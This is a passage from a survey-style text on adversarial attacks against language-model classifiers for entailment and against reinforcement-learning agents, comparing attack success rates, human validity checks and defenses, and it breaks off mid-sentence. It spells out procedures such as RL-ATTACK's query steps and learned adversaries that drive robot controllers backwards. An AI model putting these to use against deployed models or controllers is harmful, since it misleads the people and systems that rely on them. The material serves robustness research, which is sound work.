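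Replacing a word with a closely related one can also change the correct label. A more general word weakens the hypothesis, which may then no longer contradict the premise, while a more specific word strengthens it, so the premise may no longer entail it. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the premise is "You're the Desert Ghost" and the attack changes the hypothesis from "You're a living desert camel" to "You're a living desert animal". The model's answer changes from contradiction to entailment, with only 51 percent confidence. A reader might call the new pair neutral, in which case both the model's new answer and the original label would be wrong for it.

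In another example, the premise describes a man "thinking in circles of worry", and the attack changes "loops of worry" in the hypothesis to "loops of hell". The model's prediction changes from entailment to neutral, which is a defensible reading.

As precautions, Hou and colleagues made TextGrad replace only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, leave very common words unchanged, and reject antonyms listed in a lexical database. These rules should block replacing "some" with "no", but not "game" with "duet", because those two words aren't antonyms.

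The problem also affects universal triggers, short strings that an attacker attaches to any input. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) points out that triggers found with HotFlip change the meaning of NLI inputs, so the model's prediction can still be correct. It adds a semantic similarity measure to HotFlip's objective to find triggers that preserve meaning.

Edits that change the correct label are among the easiest for an attack to find, because the attack tries edits until the prediction changes, and an accurate model changes its prediction whenever the correct label changes. Even a model that labeled every possible sentence pair correctly would score close to zero against an attack that doesn't check whether its edits preserve meaning.

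### Stricter checks and human readers

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, proposed four kinds of constraint on text attacks: preserving meaning, staying grammatical, changing few characters, and not looking suspicious to a reader. They tested two attacks that swap words for synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on film and business reviews.

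Morris and colleagues asked people whether each attack's changes preserved the text's meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked only how similar two texts were. Morris and colleagues note that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if the meaning has changed, as it can when "not" is added.

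A stricter version of TextFooler kept the same search method but required replacement words to be more similar to the originals, and the altered text to be more similar to the original text, using thresholds based on human judgments. It also rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors. With these constraints, the attack's success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20 percent.

Constraints can also affect which attack looks best. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, but it allowed replacement words that were less similar to the originals. When Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both, they found GeneticAttack's search more effective.

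In other studies too, human readers have rejected many attacks counted as successful. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults judged whether texts were positive or negative. They gave the correct label to 88.78 percent of the original texts and 71.86 percent of the adversarial ones, which came from nine attacks. Hou and colleagues had four people label 100 film-review sentences that TextGrad had changed to fool a model. On average, the readers' labels matched the original ones 43.5 percent of the time. Since there were only two labels, the readers agreed with the model's new answer more often than with the original label.

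On long film reviews, *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that human accuracy was only 2 percent lower on adversarial texts than on the originals. But a long review usually expresses its opinion several times, which leaves more room for harmless changes than an eight-word hypothesis that makes a single claim. Results for short sentences are therefore probably a better guide to NLI, for which Hou and colleagues did no human check.

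Applying these findings could greatly change BERT's accuracy in the table above. GBDA's attack on hypotheses lowered it by 77.5 points, from 84.6 to 7.1 percent. If people accepted only 43.5 percent of the changes, as they did for TextGrad's, the real drop would be about 34 points, leaving accuracy at about 51 percent. If strict checks held the success rate below 20 percent, as in Morris and colleagues' tests, accuracy would stay above 67 percent. These estimates are rough because the human judgments come from reviews rather than NLI.

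They may also make BERT look more robust than it is. GBDA stops at the first text that changes the prediction, even if a later one would have done so without changing the meaning. Strict automatic checks can reject harmless edits. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who wrote attacks by hand succeeded 49 percent of the time when told to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural. This suggests that valid adversarial examples are more common than a success rate under 20 percent implies.

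### How much gradients help

Hou and colleagues compared attacks with and without gradients on three NLI tasks, changing only the hypothesis. Besides MNLI they used RTE, which asks whether one text entails another, and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. These are some of the success rates in percent against BERT:

| Attack | Uses gradients | MNLI | RTE | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
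| TextGrad | Yes | 94.1 | 71.9 | 70.5 |
| TextGrad without restarts | Yes | 91.9 | 67.4 | 65.3 |
| GBDA | Yes | 93.4 | 68.2 | 63.5 |
| HotFlip | Yes | 54.4 | 45.5 | 48.1 |
| Greedy search | No | 88.2 | 60.7 | 68.0 |
| BERT-Attack | No | 88.8 | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| TextFooler | No | 74.8 | 59.6 | 53.6 |

Every attack except GBDA was limited to changing at most a quarter of the words. The most informative comparison is between TextGrad and greedy search, because both choose from the same candidate words. TextGrad leads by 5.9 points on MNLI, 11.2 on RTE and 2.5 on QNLI. Some of that lead comes from restarting the search up to ten times when it fails. Without restarts, TextGrad does worse than greedy search on QNLI.

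Gradients therefore help, but the search method matters more, as it did on film reviews. HotFlip again does badly despite using gradients.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues' attack, RL-ATTACK, reaches even lower accuracies without the target's gradients. It needs only the probability that the target gives to the right label. It works as follows:

1. Before the attack, a copy of BERT learns to propose replacement tokens. It receives a reward for each replacement according to how far the target's confidence in the right label falls. Training uses gradients of the attacker's own weights, not the target's.
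2. To attack a new pair, the program removes each token of the hypothesis in turn and selects the three whose removal lowers the target's confidence most.
3. It tries up to 40 replacements at each of these positions and keeps those that lower the confidence most, until the answer changes or the queries run out.

This reduced BERT's accuracy to 0.90 percent on matched MNLI, after an average of 15 queries, and to 2.03 percent on SNLI, Bowman and colleagues' dataset, after an average of 13. The query counts exclude queries made during training. On SNLI, the attack changed 5.1 percent of the tokens, or about one token per sentence pair of average length.

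Part of the attack's success comes from looser constraints. The training reward can include a term for semantic similarity, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave it a weight of zero in their NLI tests. They also did not require correct grammar. Even without training, the attack reduced accuracy on matched MNLI to 3.0 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for TextFooler, which filters its replacements for meaning and grammar.

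Some attacks still produce genuine mistakes. In one example, the attack replaced the final period of a hypothesis with "g", making it end in "peopleg". BERT's answer changed from entailment, with 92 percent confidence, to neutral. A reader would see a typing error and keep the original label.

PivotAttack, by Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), uses only the target's predicted label, not its probabilities. It searches for a small group of words that keeps the prediction stable when the other words change, then replaces words in that group with close neighbors in a space designed to separate synonyms from antonyms. With 100 queries, it succeeded against BERT on 47.7 percent of matched MNLI pairs and 25.8 percent of SNLI pairs.

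The query limit strongly affects attacks of this kind. LeapAttack, which Liang and colleagues tested for comparison, had a success rate of 43.1 percent on matched MNLI with 100 queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that the same attack with 1,000 queries reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.9 percent. The share of words changed was also higher with 1,000 queries, at 15.7 percent compared with 7.6 percent.

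Attackers can manage without gradients here because hypotheses are short. Once RL-ATTACK has chosen three positions, there are only 120 possible single replacements, and it can test each by running the model. An image attacker has thousands of values to adjust, and changing any one of them slightly has almost no effect. Gradients may be more useful for longer or less ordinary text. In *WADBERT* (2026), which tests a detector of malicious web requests, the one attack that used gradients to rank words had a higher success rate than four that didn't, but the attacks also differed in other ways.

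### Recurrent networks, encoders and decoders

*On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* (Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) compared BERT with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates a running summary. BERT instead uses self-attention, which relates words to one another as a ViT relates image patches. The LSTM also had an attention layer on top, so both models used attention but processed the text differently.

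They attacked both models on the same 100 MNLI pairs, all of which both had labeled correctly, and changed only one word in each. None of the attacks used gradients. The success rates in percent were:

| Attack | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 17.8 | 9.2 |
| Synonyms from a list | 63 | 56 |
| Best attack guided by attention | 78 | 54 |
| Greedy search | 95 | 75 |

Greedy search first finds the word whose removal most affects the output, then tries replacements from the vocabulary. BERT's 20-point advantage under this attack is too large to be due to chance, but the 7-point gap for synonyms could be due to chance, given only 100 pairs.

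BERT's advantage over the LSTM on business reviews seems to come more from self-attention than from pre-training on large amounts of text. Hsieh and colleagues found that greedy search succeeded 79 percent of the time against the LSTM, 52 percent against BERT and 53 percent against a small BERT without pre-training. They could not repeat the test on MNLI because the small BERT was not accurate enough.

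The difference between the LSTM and BERT may be smaller than the attack success rates suggest. On the reviews, a version of greedy search that favors words with similar meanings succeeded 78 percent of the time against the LSTM and 50 percent against BERT. But people gave the correct label to only 52.1 percent of the texts that fooled the LSTM, compared with 68.8 percent of those that fooled BERT. If only examples that people still labeled correctly count as successes, the rates fall to about 41 and 34 percent, and the gap shrinks from 28 points to about 6.

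Hsieh and colleagues could not afford a human evaluation on MNLI, and some of the attack's changes clearly altered the correct label. For example, the premise "No, I don't know" contradicts the hypothesis "Yes, I know". The attack changed the hypothesis to "Yes, I renovated", and BERT correctly answered "neutral".

The robustness ranking of encoders, models like BERT that read the whole text in both directions, depends on the attack. Hou and colleagues compared BERT with two larger encoders, RoBERTa and ALBERT. On MNLI, HotFlip succeeded 54.4 percent of the time against BERT, 26.4 percent against RoBERTa and 29.1 percent against ALBERT, which makes the newer models look about twice as robust. TextGrad, a stronger attack, succeeded 94.1, 95.4 and 94.4 percent of the time against the same three models, so the newer models lost their advantage, as Swin did under a stronger attack.

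TextGrad's constraints differ across the three models because it takes candidate words from each target's own pre-trained version. TextFooler uses the same source of synonyms for all three. Its success rates on MNLI were 74.8 percent for BERT, 67.3 for RoBERTa and 66.0 for ALBERT. The order was reversed on RTE, at 59.6, 62.5 and 74.3 percent, so these results do not support a general ranking of the encoders.

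Decoders, such as GPT-2, read text from left to right and learn to predict the next token. The best-controlled comparisons with encoders use film reviews instead of NLI. On one such dataset, PivotAttack with 100 queries succeeded 30.6 percent of the time against the encoder BERT and 29.6 percent of the time against the decoder Qwen2.5 fine-tuned for the task. It succeeded 52.6 percent of the time against a Qwen2.5 given only instructions, so training for the task mattered far more than the difference between the two architectures. It succeeded 37.8 percent of the time against an LSTM, which agrees with Hsieh and colleagues' finding that recurrent networks are more vulnerable.

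### Defenses for NLI models

Hou and colleagues used TextGrad to attack ordinary BERT and six versions trained to be robust on RTE. The attack's success rate was 71.9 percent against ordinary BERT and between 67.5 and 87.0 percent against the robust versions. Four of the six were more vulnerable than ordinary BERT by this measure, including both versions trained on adversarial text generated in advance.

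ASCC, a defense that perturbs embeddings during training to prepare the model for word substitutions, had the best result. GBDA succeeded against it 34.7 percent of the time, about half its rate against ordinary BERT, but TextGrad succeeded 67.5 percent of the time. Testing with GBDA alone would have greatly overstated the defense's benefit.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, proposed a method, PuRe, that does not train on attacks at all. It takes the vectors that the model's last layer produces for the tokens of a text, finds the direction in which they are largest overall, and removes that component from every vector. If X is the matrix of token vectors and v₁ is that direction, the result is

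X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

The idea is that a few dominant directions give an attacker an easy way to move a text across the decision boundary. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested PuRe with BERT on SICK, a set of sentence pairs labeled for entailment. Accuracy in percent was:

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.9 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 25.1 |
| PGD on embeddings | 86.2 | 37.2 | 33.3 | 40.3 |
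| PuRe | 84.3 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 39.6 |

PuRe was about as effective as PGD training against two of the attacks and did five points better against TextBugger, but it lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. It helped the decoder Qwen2.5 much less. On film reviews, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3 to 30.4 percent for BERT and from 5.7 to 9.1 percent for Qwen2.5. Removing the three largest components from Qwen2.5's vectors raised its accuracy to 13.2 percent.

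The three test attacks are standard methods from 2018 to 2020, and none of them targets PuRe. PuRe also uses a randomized algorithm to find the direction it removes, and Athalye and colleagues showed on images that randomness can make a defense look stronger than it is. An attack that averages gradients over several runs and accounts for the removed component would be a better test.

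## How gradient attacks are aimed at a reinforcement-learning agent

A reinforcement-learning agent has no labeled correct action for each screen, so an attacker needs an objective other than a classifier's usual loss. Some objectives only change the agent's actions, while others directly target the reward it collects.

### Treating the agent's own choice as correct

Huang and colleagues assume that a trained agent plays well, so they treat its preferred action as the right one. The policy assigns probability π(a|s) to action a when the agent observes s. The loss is −log π(a*|s), where a* is the most probable action, and FGSM perturbs the screen to raise this loss. If a* was a mistake, the attack may improve the agent's play.

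Changing an agent's action doesn't always change what happens in the game. Kos and Song (2017) note in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* that Pong has six actions but only three effects: moving the paddle up, moving it down and doing nothing. An attack can therefore switch the agent to a different action that has the same effect.

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) uses Carlini and Wagner's method to push the agent towards the action it ranks lowest. If the agent ranks its actions correctly, this does more harm than an arbitrary change of action.

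### Restoring a DQN's gradient

A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a Q-value for each action rather than a probability. The Q-value estimates the discounted future reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays optimally afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, which amounts to giving that action a probability of 1. A tiny change to a pixel changes the Q-values but almost never their order, so the probability stays at 1, the loss stays at −log 1 = 0, and the gradient is zero for almost every screen.

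Huang and colleagues restore a gradient by applying a softmax to the Q-values:

p(a) = exp(Q(s, a) / T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b) / T)

They set the temperature T to 1 and use these probabilities only to compute the perturbation. During play, the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

For example, suppose that an observation has two values and that the Q-values are 2.0 for "up" and 1.5 for "down". The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. Suppose also that the gradient of the Q-value is (1, −2) for "up" and (−1, 1) for "down". The gradient of the loss is then

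−(1 − 0.62) × [ (1, −2) − (−1, 1) ] = −0.38 × (2, −3) = (−0.76, 1.14)

FGSM therefore lowers the first value and raises the second. If the Q-values are linear over this range, the results are:

| Budget | Q-value of "up" | Q-value of "down" | Softmax probability of "up" | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.62 | up |
| 0.05 | 1.85 | 1.60 | 0.56 | up |
| 0.12 | 1.64 | 1.74 | 0.48 | down |

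With a budget of 0.05, the attack raises the loss but doesn't change the agent's action, so the agent loses no reward. But an agent that samples its actions from these probabilities would already choose "down" more often.

The softmax can also fail when Q-values are far apart. If two Q-values differ by 50, the worse action gets a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², and the gradient nearly vanishes again, as it does for an overconfident image classifier. A higher temperature or a margin loss would avoid this.

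PGD uses the same loss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, attack DQNs with K steps of size ε/K, each aimed at raising the loss on the action the agent preferred for the original screen. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, use the same rule in a software library for testing agents, with ten steps by default. These steps add up to exactly the budget ε, as they do in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' image tests, so larger steps might do more damage.

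### Attacks on continuous actions

An agent that controls a simulated robot outputs a set of numbers, such as the torque for each joint, rather than ranking a list of actions. The policy typically computes a mean action μ(s) and adds random noise to it.

One way to attack such an agent is to push its action toward a target a. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a single step of L2 length η:

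x′ = x − η · ∇ₓ‖μ(x) − a‖² / ‖ ∇ₓ‖μ(x) − a‖² ‖₂

They choose a random target within 0.00005 of the agent's own action in each component. A target this close only sets a direction. The resulting noise reliably affects the action but is not aimed at a harmful one. An attacker who knew of a harmful action could use it as the target instead.

The maximal action difference attack, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, moves the action as far as possible from the original one in any direction. It looks for the observation ŝ within the budget that maximizes

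D(ŝ) = (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

Σ holds the variance of the policy's noise in each component of the action. Dividing by it gives more weight to components with less noise. A change of 0.1 in a component adds 1 to D if the noise there has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.04 if the standard deviation is 0.5.

FGSM can't take its usual step here because D is at its minimum, zero, at the original observation, so its gradient there is zero. For example, if μ(s) = 3s and the noise has a variance of 1, a perturbation δ gives D = 9δ². The slope, 18δ, is 0 at the start and 0.18 when δ is 0.01. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to each gradient step, which moves the search away from the starting point.

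### Lowering the critic's estimate

Neither of these losses includes reward. Many training methods also produce a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. An attacker can follow the critic's gradient back through the policy to find a perturbation that leads the agent to an action with a low estimate. Schott and colleagues use the step

x′ = x − η · ∇ₓq(x̄, μ(x)) / ‖∇ₓq(x̄, μ(x))‖₂

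where q is the critic and x̄ is the original observation, which the program treats as a constant. Only the policy receives the perturbed observation, because the robot itself has not moved.

An earlier critic attack, by Pattanaik and colleagues, took the gradient through both of the critic's inputs, the state and the action. Suppose that the true state is s = 0, the policy is μ(s) = 1 − s, and the critic's estimate is Q(s, a) = 5s + 2a. Without an attack, the agent takes action 1, for an estimated reward of 2. With a budget of 0.1, the correct attack changes only the state shown to the agent, to 0.1, so the agent takes action 0.9 and the estimate falls to 1.8. If the attacker also changes the critic's state input, the estimate becomes 5s + 2(1 − s) = 2 + 3s, so the attacker lowers s to reduce it. The agent then sees −0.1 and takes action 1.1, which helps the agent by raising the estimate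 for its true state to 2.2. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected version more successful.

Some widely used training methods, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), learn only V(s), an estimate of the future reward from a state, with no separate estimate for each action. An attacker can search for an observation that minimizes V, but an observation with a low V may still lead the agent to a sensible action. In the 2020 tests, this attack barely affected a PPO agent that controlled a walking robot, so testing with it alone would have made the agent look robust.

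Zhang and colleagues' solution, the Robust Sarsa attack, is to train a new critic by watching the finished agent act. For each observed step from (s, a) to (s′, a′) with reward r, the training loss is

[ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ · max over nearby â of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

The first term makes the estimates consistent from one step to the next. The second penalizes a critic whose estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly, because such a critic gives the attacker a misleading direction. On an ordinary PPO agent controlling a hopping robot, the attack left an average return of 779 with the second term and 2,757 without it. On a humanoid robot with the same kind of agent, however, the attack did more damage without the second term.

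### When only the observation changes

To analyze these attacks, Zhang and colleagues defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent in state s takes action a, receives a reward R(s, a, s′) and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). The adversarial version adds a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the agent in state s. The agent acts on the false observation, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state. For example, a car with a false GPS reading steers according to the false position and can hit a wall near its true position.

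For a fixed policy, the expected return under the most damaging attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

V appears on both sides because the value of the next state is also calculated with the attack continuing. When the states are few enough to list, a program can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the values converge.

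Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with an example that has three states and two actions. The best policy without an attacker earns 1 at every step, for a total of 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. If the attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one, it can make this policy choose wrongly every time, and the total falls to 0. An agent that ignores its observations and flips a coin earns 50 on average, with or without the attack. A policy that is optimal without an attacker can therefore perform worst under attack, although an attacker limited to the usual small changes to observations could not swap states so freely.

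They also proved that the loss of return is at most a constant times the largest shift that the attacker can cause in the policy's action probabilities. This result motivates the maximal action difference attack but does not guarantee that it will do harm, because a large shift may not reduce the return at all. The bound is also very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is about 19,800, although no agent can lose more than 200. The bound is therefore useful only when the shift is below about one percentage point.

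### Why the worst single step may not be the worst attack

Suppose that an agent expects to earn 10 more points, and that an attacker can cause any one of three mistakes:

| Mistake | Reward at this step | Total if the attack then stops | Total if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumbling | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Taking a long detour | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Stepping onto a narrow bridge | 1 | 9 | 1 |

An attacker who minimizes the immediate reward makes the agent stumble. An attacker who uses an ordinary critic chooses the detour, because a critic trained on undisturbed play estimates the total reward the agent would collect if the attack stopped. The bridge looks harmless by both measures, but one more false observation there makes the agent fall, so an attacker who can continue should choose the bridge. Schott and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent in open ground can recover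 even when it loses almost all information, but one on a narrow bridge cannot.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can have this kind of weakness without using a neural network. Its example agent crosses a small grid using a table that lists an action for each square. The agent earns 1 point at the target and loses 1 whenever it enters a trap. It always reaches the target when undisturbed, but an attacker who can shift its observed position by one square makes it enter a trap repeatedly.

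The table has no input gradient, so the linear account of adversarial examples can't explain the failure. The fault is in the policy, which takes a route that is safe only if the agent knows exactly where it is, a kind of fragility that a classifier making a single decision can't have. A controller with a memory of past observations avoided nearly all of the loss against the same attacker.

### Choosing when to attack

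Huang and colleagues perturb every screen, which makes the attack easier to detect than one that perturbs only some of them. Many of the perturbations also have little effect. In Pong, for example, moving the paddle the wrong way rarely matters while the ball is far away. An attacker who may perturb only some steps has to choose which ones. An episode of 1,000 steps allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ schedules, too many to try, so researchers rely on simple rules.

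Kos and Song attacked a Pong agent only when its estimate V(s) of future reward, computed from the unaltered screen, exceeded 1.4. They reasoned that the agent is then close to scoring. Under this rule, they perturbed about 120 frames per episode and did far more damage than by perturbing every tenth frame (about 125 frames). They tested one agent on one game with one threshold, so the result shows that timing can matter but doesn't show how well the rule works in general.

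They also tried computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between. This worked as well as computing one for every frame and required only a tenth of the gradients.

Lin and colleagues time their attack by how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst:

c(s) = max over a of π(a|s) − min over a of π(a|s)

For a DQN, the attacker first turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, then attacks whenever c(s), the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities, reaches a chosen threshold. This gap is a better guide than the state value V to how much the choice of action matters. If two actions have Q-values of 5.0 and 4.9, the agent expects a high reward from either, and c is only 0.05. If the Q-values are 0.5 and −0.5, the agent expects less reward but would lose more by choosing the wrong action, and c is 0.46. For agents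 that output probabilities directly, c measures only confidence, and an agent can be confident about a choice that hardly matters.

Across five Atari games, Lin and colleagues attacked about 25 percent of steps on average and achieved the same effect as attacking every step. Choosing when to attack saves the attacker effort but doesn't increase the greatest possible damage, since an attacker who may perturb every step can also choose to perturb only some.

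The size of a perturbation can also vary from step to step. Schott and colleagues reduce it where mistakes would greatly lower the return, because they use attacks to train agents, and an agent that always fails learns nothing. They choose the largest perturbation that still lets the agent earn the worst-case return plus a fraction α of the gap between that and the undisturbed return. If those returns are 20 and 100 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to earn 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. A second learned critic estimates the return for each of 40 possible sizes.

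### Planning over an episode

An attacker can also try to lead the agent to a particular state. Lin and colleagues' "enchanting attack" first trains a model to predict future screens from the current screen and a sequence of actions. The attack then samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted results are closest to the target state, and samples again from sequences like those. It perturbs the current screen so that the agent takes the first planned action, then plans again from the next screen. In three of the five games, it reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70 percent of the time. It did worse in the two games with several randomly moving enemies, where the predictions were less accurate.

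Zhang and colleagues' 2021 attack learns to plan by trial and error. With the agent's policy fixed, choosing false observations is itself an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which the attacker's action is a perturbation and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The training works as follows:

1. A second neural network, the adversary, receives the true state and outputs a perturbation.
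2. The program clips the perturbed state to the budget and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent acts. If it earns a reward of r, the adversary receives −r.
4. After a batch of steps, a standard algorithm such as PPO updates the adversary's weights to increase its total reward.

On a simulated four-legged robot, the agent's average return was 1,759 under the maximal action difference attack, 268 under Robust Sarsa and −872 under the learned adversary, which made the robot walk backwards. For both Robust Sarsa and the learned adversary, the researchers report the strongest result from several settings, so some of the advantage these attacks have over the simpler one may come from a more thorough search. The researchers put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing their adversary because a neural network may not find the best attack.

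This approach is difficult with images, since an adversary for an Atari game would have to choose a change for every pixel at every step. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution by Sun and colleagues in which a learned adversary chooses only how the agent's action should change. A numerical search then finds a perturbation of the screen that causes that change.

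Nakanishi and colleagues themselves avoid training a separate adversary. They show that the value to an attacker of displaying s̃ in state s can come from the agent's own critic:

Q_attacker(s, s̃) = −Σₐ π(a|s̃) Q(s, a)

This holds if the critic has learned to estimate returns under continued attack. It would then estimate the last column of the table of mistakes, so an attacker who minimized its estimate one step at a time would choose the bridge. Whether an attack is one-step or long-term therefore depends on what the critic predicts, not on how many steps the attacker computes at once.

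Most of these methods still need gradients through the victim's policy, even if their timing or plans do not:

| Attack | What sets its aim or timing | How it finds the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the preferred action | The policy's output | Gradient through the policy |
| Maximal action difference | The policy's output | Gradient through the policy |
| Critic attack, Robust Sarsa | An estimate of future reward | Gradient through the critic and the policy |
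| Timed attack | V(s) or the preference gap | Gradient through the policy |
| Enchanting attack | Predicted screens and sampled plans | Gradient through the policy |
| Learned adversary | Trial and error | Output of the adversary's own network |

An agent with masked gradients could therefore look robust to every attack in the table except the last, the learned adversary. That attack can be used to check the results of the others, as Square Attack is for image classifiers, but it has to observe the true states and rewards over many episodes with the victim.

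## How much reward agents lose, and which agents lose most

Gradient attacks can make a game-playing agent lose nearly all of its points, sometimes with changes too small for an 8-bit image to store. Robot controllers that take a few numbers as input instead of screen images also fail, though researchers usually allow the attacker larger changes. The size of the loss depends on the learning algorithm, the task and the aim of the attack, and no algorithm is the most fragile on every task.

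### Four Atari games and three learning algorithms

Huang and colleagues ran the first systematic test of attacks on trained agents. They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three learning algorithms: DQN, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). TRPO and A3C train a policy that outputs a probability for each action. All the agents had the same network design. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random weights and kept at most three of the best. Each reported result is an average over ten plays of the game.

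FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.001, a quarter of a gray level, often cut an agent's return by half or more. DQN agents lost more than TRPO and A3C agents, most clearly on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

At the same ε, L1 attacks reduced agents' reward the most, partly because of how Huang and colleagues matched the budgets. Their matching let the L1 attacker use every perturbation available to the L2 and L∞ attackers, and many more.

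The agents shared a network design, so the design can't explain why DQNs lost more. Their training algorithms differed, and so did the way they chose actions. A DQN always takes its top-ranked action, while TRPO and A3C agents sample from their action probabilities. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the better of two actions from 0.52 to 0.48. A DQN with those softmax probabilities switches to the worse action every time it sees that screen, while a sampling agent chooses the better action only four percentage points less often. Part of the DQN's fragility may therefore come from how it picks actions rather than from what it learned.

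The number of agents was also small, and for some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one was good enough to test. The softmax that Huang and colleagues added to get a gradient from the DQN is a lesser concern, because if it misdirected the attack, the DQNs would be even more fragile than they appeared.

### Atari agents at one gray level

Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked ordinary DQNs on five games with a budget of 0.004, about one gray level. These are average scores over 15 games:

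| Game | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 4 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bank Heist | 222.0 | 17.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −21.0 | −20.7 | −21.0 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 7.4 | −2.8 | 3.8 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A score of −21 in Pong means the agent lost every point. Zhang and colleagues found the same collapse in 2020 tests, where ten-step PGD at 1/255 lowered scores from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in Bank Heist. Without an attack, their Bank Heist agent scored almost six times as high as Fischer and colleagues' agent, so playing well did not make it robust.

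In the table, PGD does barely more damage than FGSM because agents have so little reward left to lose after FGSM. PGD's advantage is visible against an agent that is already partly robust. Fischer and colleagues also trained DQNs on screens perturbed to reinforce whichever action the network preferred. On Pong, such an agent scored 20.5 without an attack, −5.8 under FGSM, −12.9 under four-step PGD and −13.7 under 50-step PGD.

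These attacks are somewhat stronger than an attack on a real video feed would be. The agent receives the last four frames together, and the program perturbs all four again at each step, so the same frame can look different each time the agent receives it. An attacker on a real feed could alter each frame only once, as it arrived.

### Robots that read a few numbers

MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which agents learn to move simulated robots. A controller typically reads joint angles and speeds and earns reward mainly for moving forward. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues attacked agents trained with PPO on four robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the HalfCheetah, which runs in a flat two-dimensional world, and the four-legged Ant. These are average returns over 50 episodes:

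| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers read | 11 | 17 | 17 | 111 |
| L-infinity budget | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| No attack | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| Learned adversary | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |

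The budgets apply to normalized readings. If normalizing means dividing each reading by its standard deviation, as is common, a budget of 0.15 is 15 percent of a standard deviation. For a reading that stays within two standard deviations of its mean, that is nearly 4 percent of the range, about ten times the share of a pixel's range that one gray level covers. The tables therefore show that robot controllers and Atari agents both fail at the budgets researchers chose for them, but not that they are equally fragile.

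An agent with few inputs can still lose most of its reward when the budget is large. In the 2020 tests, an agent balancing a pole on a cart had only four inputs, but its return fell from 1,000 to 92 at a budget of 0.3. Among the four robots above, the share of return lost under the learned adversary rises with ε√n, the estimate based on the number of inputs n. From lowest to highest, the order is Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. Four robots are too few to confirm the estimate, and the tasks differ in other ways. For example, Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, which limits how much reward it can lose by moving backwards.

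The learning algorithm matters as well, but its effect changes with the task. Nakanishi and colleagues compared PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for earning a high return. They used the same four budgets and recorded the lowest return under any of their attacks:

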